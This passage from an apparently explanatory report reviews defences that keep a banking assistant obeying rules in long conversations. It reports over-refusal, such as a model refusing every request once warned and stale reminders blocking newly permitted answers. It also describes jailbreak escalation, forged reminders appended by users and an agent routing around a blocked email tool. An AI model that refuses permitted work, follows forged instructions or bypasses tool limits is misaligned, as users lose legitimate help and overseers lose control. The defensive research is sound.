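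The word "safe" is misleading, because at this depth the model breaks the rule in half its answers. A bank that can tolerate violations in 5% of answers needs a much stricter threshold. Mistral's compliance had already fallen to 73% at turn 5, three turns after it received the rules. Even if a reminder fully restored the starting conditions, compliance would presumably fall back to about 73% three turns later.

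The figures are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 5.0 to 16.7 turns for Mistral and 5.0 to 10.5 for Qwen, and both start at the earliest depth tested. Safe turn depth is defined for the condition with added cloud-tool descriptions, but Qwen's figure of 7.1 turns fits only the condition without them. With the descriptions, Qwen obeyed the ban in 10% of answers at turn 5, so it had no safe depth in the range tested.

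Gamage never tested re-injection. The paper's abstract presents it as restoring compliance, but none of the three conditions restated the rules. The proposed intervals are based on how quickly compliance with one formatting rule declined. The bank can still use the method by measuring its own violation rate at several depths and restating the rules at the depth where that rate exceeds what it can accept.

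Gamage also suggests converting the depth into a token budget, about 15,000 tokens for Mistral, and ending or resetting the session when the budget runs out. This needs no reminder, though a customer would notice the conversation starting again.

### Reminders at fixed token intervals

Rivasseau (2025), in *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, proposes inserting control text after every $t$ tokens. If the system prompt has $s_p$ tokens, each reminder has $s_r$ and the whole context has $l$, then instructions make up this share of the context:

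$$\frac{s}{l} = \frac{s_p}{l} + \frac{s_r}{t}$$

As the conversation grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same.

If the bank adds a 150-token reminder every 7 turns and each turn has 1,200 tokens, there are 8,400 tokens between reminders. The reminders add about 1.8% (150/8,400) to the text the bank pays for, and they keep the share of instructions from falling below about that level. In a 100,000-token conversation, a 200-token system prompt would make up 0.2% of the context alone, and the prompt and reminders together would make up about 2%.

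Keeping old reminders in the conversation uses more tokens than removing them. After 70 turns, ten reminders would add 1,500 tokens to an 84,000-token conversation. If the software attached one reminder to every message and then removed it, each request would carry only 150 extra tokens, less than 0.2% of a conversation that long. The assistant would also never be more than one message away from the rule.

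Rivasseau ran no experiment. Some tokens get far more attention than others, so a fixed share of the tokens doesn't guarantee a fixed share of the model's attention, contrary to what Rivasseau assumes. In the previous section's example, a 200-token rule got 4% of the attention among 100,000 tokens of other text. Adding eleven 150-token reminders that score as high as the rule would raise the combined share to about 27%. If the reminders scored lower than the conversation around them, their share of attention would be smaller than their share of the tokens.

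In the same calculation, a single reminder just before the answer raises the share only from 4% to 7%, because the formula doesn't include position. The bank can check whether position matters by comparing one late reminder with eleven spread through the conversation. If the single reminder works about as well, closeness to the answer matters more than the number of copies.

### Reminders of rules that have changed

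Reminding a model of a restriction can make it follow an outdated rule if the record behind the reminder hasn't been updated. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models in five conversations each, after the user had changed or withdrawn a rule. In one, the user first wanted every answer to end with "END" and later changed it to "DONE". Given only the conversation, models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. When the researchers restated the old rule, models followed it in 26 of 35 (74.3%). With an updated record, they followed it in none.

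If the bank starts allowing recommendations from an approved list, it has to update its reminders at the same time. Otherwise the old reminder will override the new permission, and the assistant will refuse requests the bank now wants it to answer.

Small models sometimes follow withdrawn rules even without a stale reminder. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026, not the Zhu behind StateTrack-Bench) asked models to add extra functions to their code and later withdrew one of the requests. Qwen3-8B still obeyed the withdrawn request in 1% of cases with two requests and in 40% with eight. Two stronger models did not have this problem.

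Zhu then had software compile the requests still in force into a single specification. This cut the rate by 19 percentage points compared with checking each answer and retrying, though delivering each answer took about one and a half times the resources. Further repairs, including restating selected rules at the end of the specification, added no detectable gain. Extra reminders may be unnecessary where software can rewrite the whole input as a short list of current rules, but a bank can't easily do that to a customer's conversation.

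A one-sentence note that a rule no longer applied gave about a third of the benefit of the full specification. In *StateWise*, however, listing withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading made a small model follow them more. The results may differ because of the wording, the model or the number of rules listed. Until someone tests this, a reminder that contains only the current rules is safer.

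### Reminders in products

Anthropic uses reminders in its own chat service. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, says that Anthropic may add a long-conversation reminder to the end of a person's message to help Claude remember its instructions. The prompt tells Claude to follow the reminder where it's relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. Anthropic can also send other reminders when a classifier flags a message, which is similar to a subject trigger.

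Because of this placement, Claude could confuse Anthropic's text with the user's. A person could end a message with a fake reminder, so Anthropic warns Claude about this in the prompt and adds that it will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions. Claude can therefore distrust any reminder that loosens a rule, whoever appears to have written it. A fake reminder that tightens a rule could still cause over-refusal, but Claude would be refusing the person who wrote it. The bank could put the same principle in its system prompt.

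Some users disliked an earlier version of the reminder, which Anthropic tested in September and October 2025, according to Rivasseau. Its instructions were to stay objective and watch for signs of excessive emotional dependence. Users complained that it kept returning Claude to its standard personality. UX Magazine quoted one who said that every long conversation had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. Others said productive work ended when reminders appeared in Claude's visible reasoning and Claude became critical.

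These complaints suggest that the reminders changed Claude's behaviour, and Rivasseau takes them as evidence that the reminders worked. But a change of tone doesn't show that Claude followed a restriction better, and the complaints don't show how many conversations the reminders spoiled. The reminders' content probably mattered too, since an instruction to look for emotional dependence, unlike a rule about funds, invites suspicion. The bank can make its reminder less likely to interrupt the conversation by keeping it short and not asking the assistant to acknowledge it, since an acknowledgement would be a reply to text the customer can't see.

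Over-refusal is the drawback of reminders that researchers have measured least. To check for it, the bank could run its conversations about fees with a reminder, with a neutral note of the same length, and with neither. Each conversation would end with both forbidden and permitted questions. Comparing the reminder with the neutral note would show whether the reminder's content matters or any interruption has the same effect. Zhu used a placebo of this kind, and the withdrawal note still had an effect.

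A model can also ignore a reminder. When an agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments three times in its last 20 calls, OpenDev inserts a warning. If the agent repeats the call, OpenDev stops it and asks the user whether to continue. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* explains that a model cannot bypass a halt like this, though it can disregard inserted text.

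## Defences that do not rely on repeating the instruction

Repeating an instruction works only if the model follows it, and it leaves the rest of the context unchanged. A developer can also change which parts of the history the model receives, train the model to keep following early rules, adjust its internal activity while it writes, or check its output before it takes effect. A developer who uses another company's model over the internet can usually change the history and check the output without that company's help. Training the model or adjusting its internal activity requires either the model's weights or help from the company that runs it.

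### Keeping rules apart from the conversation

Software that trims old messages may cut a rule the user stated partway through a chat. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced role-aware episodic attention, which stores rules separately from the conversation. The team's revised version is *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

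A small classifier reads each user message and decides whether it sets a standing rule, such as keeping all future answers under 200 words. The software puts standing rules at the front of every later input. It stores the other exchanges separately and includes only those the next answer seems to need. It compares the new message with each earlier reply. If the cosine similarity is above 0.7, the model receives the whole exchange. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it receives the user's message and a compressed version of the reply. Below 0.5, it receives neither, though a later message can bring the exchange back.

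With Mistral-7B, a small open model, this raised the score for following standing instructions from 5.76 to 8.18, apparently out of 10. The separate store for rules was essential, as the score fell to 1.95 when Hong and colleagues removed it but kept the selection of exchanges. One of their example rules, to begin every answer with the letter "o", has nothing in common with a later question about sport, so a search by topic discards it. The bank's rule is about investments and would survive many such searches, but the bank has no reason to risk losing it.

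The model's own earlier replies seem to have caused much of the drop in score. The score was 6.63 with every earlier reply kept and 7.89 with every reply dropped. Choosing replies carefully added only another 0.29. The improvement from dropping replies is consistent with the model having imitated its earlier failures, though a shorter context could also explain it. The 2025 paper incorrectly attributes the problem to standard attention weighting all tokens equally. The 2026 version offers only a "working hypothesis" that the way software builds the context contributes to the problem.

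Neither version compares related with unrelated conversation, and the way the system selects exchanges could increase $D$. If the bank's customer asks which fund to buy, the software will tend to keep the talk about fees and drop the talk about gardening. In the earlier invented example, the assistant recommended a fund in 30% of trials after fees, 16% after gardening and 10% with no added text. If the software kept all the talk about fees and dropped all the talk about gardening, the rates would be about 30% after fees and 10% after gardening. $D$ would rise from 14 to 20 points, even though the assistant would recommend a fund less often after gardening and no more often after fees. The method is therefore better suited to rules weakened by length than to rules weakened by related text.

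In a test with 418 messages, the classifier found 89% of the standing rules, but 38% of the messages it labelled as rules were not rules. Missing a rule is the worse mistake, since leaving out all the true rules cut the score to about 2.0, while adding one irrelevant message to the store left it at about 7.7. The bank avoids these errors because it already knows its rule and can keep it in the system prompt.

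The system also cut the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds in conversations with more than 60 turns, but raised it by 12% in two-turn conversations. The compression requires two trained add-ons to the model, and Hong and colleagues tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters. A bank without access to the model's weights could still store its rule outside the conversation history and leave out old turns.

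### Starting a new session

Starting a new session removes all the related text, along with any earlier replies the assistant might copy. In the invented example, this should lower the violation rate from 30% to the starting rate of 10%.

No study covered here measures how well starting a new session restores a restriction. The nearest evidence is about the drawback of losing earlier context. When Hong and colleagues gave Mistral only the last five exchanges of a long conversation, the quality of its answers fell from 6.32 to 5.03 out of 10. A new session would also require a customer who has just explained their savings and plans to do so again, which they won't want to do.

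The bank could start the new session with a short note of facts, such as the customer's age and when they will need the money. The note should leave out the discussion of fees and anything the assistant said about particular funds. The software must also add the system prompt separately, rather than rely on the note to state the rule.

### Training a model to keep following early instructions

While developing Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, Meta found that early versions stopped following an instruction after a few turns, so its researchers devised a training method called Ghost Attention. They took existing dialogues, attached an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" to every user message, and had the model write replies. They then deleted the instruction from every message except the first and trained the model on these dialogues, computing the loss only on the final reply. The model learned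 to answer as if the user had just repeated the instruction.

To test Ghost Attention, people asked the model about a hobby or persona set in the first message. Without the training, the model answered correctly 100% of the time at turn 2, 10% at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With it, the model was still correct every time at turn 20. But these questions mainly test recall, not whether the model obeys a rule. Ghost Attention can't have solved the general problem, since Li and colleagues later saw LLaMA2-chat-70B, which was trained with it, drift from its system prompts.

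The bank could adapt the method if it ran an open model. It would write permitted conversations about fees and put the rule just before the final question to get a compliant answer. It would then delete that copy of the rule and train the model on the rest, so the training would cover the related context that worries the bank. It should include permitted questions too, or the model might learn to refuse anything about funds. Meta's tests don't show whether the method works for prohibitions.

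*LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training set for teaching refusals that comes closer to using related text. A different team made the LongSafety benchmark described earlier. The training set has 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens, each ending with a safe answer. In five of the eight kinds of task, the long text is harmless and only the question is harmful or misleading. For some of these tasks, the researchers searched for documents on the subject of the question.

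They trained six open models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on multiple-choice questions about long texts. When a harmless text was paired with a harmful question, the share of safe choices rose in all six models, by between 4 percentage points (Qwen2.5-1.5B) and 26 percentage points (Qwen2.5-7B). General ability held steady or improved. Training the larger models took 16 high-end graphics processors, but most of the improvement came within the first 3,200 examples.

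It is less clear that the long texts were what helped. Huang, Liu and colleagues also trained two models on the same questions and answers without the long texts. Both versions of the training included the same general data on handling long inputs. The table shows the share of safe choices across the whole test:

| Model | Before training | Questions and answers only | With the long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
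| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4% | 59.1% | 63.7% |

Huang, Liu and colleagues conclude that safety in long contexts requires training on long contexts. The direction of their results supports this, but short examples alone produced a little over 60% of the gain. Adding long texts contributed another 4 or 5 points, which is about two standard errors with 1,000 test questions. Choosing a safe answer from a list is also easier than writing one, and their tests of general ability don't measure over-refusal.

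Hung and colleagues trained models on conversations in which academic discussion led up to a harmful request, with answers that continued the discussion but left out the harmful details. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 66% for Qwen3-8B and from 83% to 74% for LLaMA-3-8B. Qwen3-8B had generated the training conversations, which may be why it benefited more.

These gains probably overstate how much the training would help with new requests, because Hung and colleagues based it on all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which they also used for testing. The tests used adversarial rewording as well as academic text, so they don't show how many of the remaining failures come from the academic text alone.

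### Changing the model's internal activity

Activation capping, the method that Lu and colleagues used to limit drift from a model's default character, acts while the model writes. It measures how far the internal activity lies along the Assistant Axis and corrects the activity only when it falls below a set level:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of the model's internal activity at one layer, $v$ is the direction of the axis, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the position along it, and $\tau$ is the minimum. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. If the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the direction of the default character, and if it is 6, the formula leaves $h$ unchanged.

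Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the average position of ordinary assistant replies and applied it to 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. Harmful answers to prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. At that rate, a model that had complied with 80% of these prompts would still comply with about 32%. Lu and colleagues also used the same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the figures may somewhat overstate the benefit.

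Capping is suited to failures in which the model leaves its usual character. It would probably do little for the bank, because the bank's assistant can recommend a fund while staying in character.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, used a small add-on to give a model general values. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 conversations and stories illustrating Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and a matching set based on a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical content. They trained one add-on on each set and subtracted the second from the first, to remove whatever came from the style of the documents:

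$$W' = W + \alpha\,(\Delta_{\text{constitution}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})$$

$W$ stands for the model's original weights, each $\Delta$ for the change that one add-on makes, and $\alpha$ for a strength that the operator can adjust for each session. The training documents contained no jailbreaks. The combined add-on for Qwen3.5-4B, the model in the main tests, has about 426,000 parameters, roughly 0.01% of the model.

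The most direct evidence on fading instructions comes from a test in which Lowet and Kurzeja put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book on the history of the horse between the system prompt and a jailbreak attempt. A safety instruction in the system prompt helped when the attempt followed immediately, but its benefit shrank as the book text grew, until the model did worse than with no system prompt. The adapters kept working throughout. They act on every token the model processes, so distance from the start of the context doesn't weaken them in the same way.

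Lost attention can't fully explain this. If the system prompt had only lost its influence, the model should have ended up at the same level as with no system prompt, not below it. Lowet and Kurzeja don't explain the difference. They conclude that adapters entirely avoid the problem of long contexts, but this test covered one small model and one type of attack. They left out three other types because the added text alone changed those results too much to compare. The horse book, like the talk about gardening, is unrelated context, so the test doesn't show whether adapters would work as well after related text.

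They also tested two attacks in which an attacker moves gradually from harmless topics towards a harmful one. On Qwen3.5-4B, the adapters lowered attack success from 99% to between 65% and 83% for one attack, and from 95% to between 47% and 67% for the other, depending on the training run. System prompts lowered it by no more than 5 percentage points. Even with the adapters, most of these attacks still worked.

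The defence made the model much less useful as a general assistant. The model refused between 12% and 40% of harmless questions that sound alarming, up from 5%. Its success rate on programming tasks fell from 46% to between 24% and 27%, and its accuracy in using tools fell by 8 to 18 points. Applying the defence at a lower strength would reduce over-refusal but also weaken the protection. Since the constitution doesn't forbid naming funds, the bank would have to train an adapter on documents about its own rule, a use that Lowet and Kurzeja didn't test.

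### Checking the request or the answer

A separate model can compare a request or an answer with a written policy. Hung and colleagues used gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies whatever policy its user supplies. It assessed each request and wrote advice that the main model should join academic discussion but withhold harmful details. The software then added this advice to the main model's context.

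Attack success on Qwen3-8B fell from 100% to 61%. LLaMA-3-8B refused every request, even harmless ones, once it received the warnings. A safeguard that advises the main model depends on how that model responds to advice, so it has some of the same weaknesses as a reminder.

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTINEL, a system that runs at intervals while the model writes. It looks for parts of the request and the unfinished answer that match in meaning, on the theory that they reveal what the user really wants. It scores those parts for harmfulness and stops the answer if the score is too high. Attack success fell to about 5% or less on the models highlighted in the paper. The researchers set the threshold so that SENTINEL should stop only about 2.5% of harmless requests.

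SENTINEL uses the main model's internal activity, so it isn't fully independent of that model, and Chen and colleagues tested its protection only against adversarial prompts. After a long conversation about fees, much of the context would match an answer about funds, which might make it harder for SENTINEL to isolate the part that matters. SENTINEL also measures harmfulness, and a fund recommendation isn't harmful in that sense.

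A simpler check would suit the bank better. Before the customer sees an answer, a second model receives the rule, the customer's last question and the answer, and decides whether the answer recommends an investment. It doesn't receive the twenty turns about fees, so they can affect its decision only through the wording of the question and answer. If it caught 90% of violations after either conversation, the invented rates of 30% and 16% would fall to 3% and 1.6%, and $D$ would fall from 14 points to 1.4.

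The main drawback is that the check also blocks permitted answers. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 answers break the rule. A check that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted answers would block about 14 violations and 49 permitted answers. The bank could block fewer permitted answers by sending the second model only answers that name a fund, but it would then miss recommendations that don't name one. Checking answers is still better than checking questions, because many questions about funds have permitted answers.

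Restrictions on actions can be much firmer, because ordinary software carries out the actions and can enforce the limits. If the bank's payment system rejects any transfer above a limit, a long conversation can't weaken that limit. The same applies to an agent that needs approval to delete emails, provided the email system itself waits for the approval. The limit must cover every route to the action, since an agent blocked from using the email tool may still be able to send messages by running commands. Even when tool limits stop the assistant from buying a fund, it can still recommend one in conversation.

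### Choosing a defence for the bank

None of these defences has a published comparison between related and unrelated text of the same length. Some of the tests come closer than others:

| Defence | Text used to test it |
|---|---|
| Role-aware episodic attention | Ordinary conversations, some very long |
| New session | No direct test |
| Ghost Attention | Ordinary dialogues of up to 20 turns |
| LongSafety training set | Long documents, some on the subject of a harmful question |
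| Hung and colleagues' fine-tuning and safeguard | Academic discussion followed by adversarial requests |
| Activation capping | Adversarial personas and a few conversations that drifted |
| Constitutional adapters | A long unrelated book before an adversarial request; adversarial conversations |
| SENTINEL | Adversarial prompts |

If the assistant can no longer state the rule, the bank should first change how it handles the conversation history. Putting the rule in a system prompt that the software never trims keeps it in the input. If the assistant can't state the rule even when it is in the input, the easiest thing to try is leaving out old turns or starting a new session. Training along the lines of Ghost Attention makes sense only if the bank runs its own model and these simpler changes fail.

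Better storage of a rule won't help much if the assistant can already repeat the rule but doesn't apply it. If the assistant is copying its earlier replies, dropping them from the context or starting a new session removes what it copies. If talk about fees makes it too likely to give a recommendation, the bank should check its answer. The assistant could probably do this check itself in a fresh context, if it can identify its own violation when given a separate copy of the conversation.

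Where a breach would have serious consequences, the bank shouldn't rely on the assistant's judgement at all. It should hold each answer until it passes the check, and replace a blocked answer with a prepared one that explains how to compare funds and offers an appointment with an adviser. The assistant should have no tool that can buy an investment without a person's approval.
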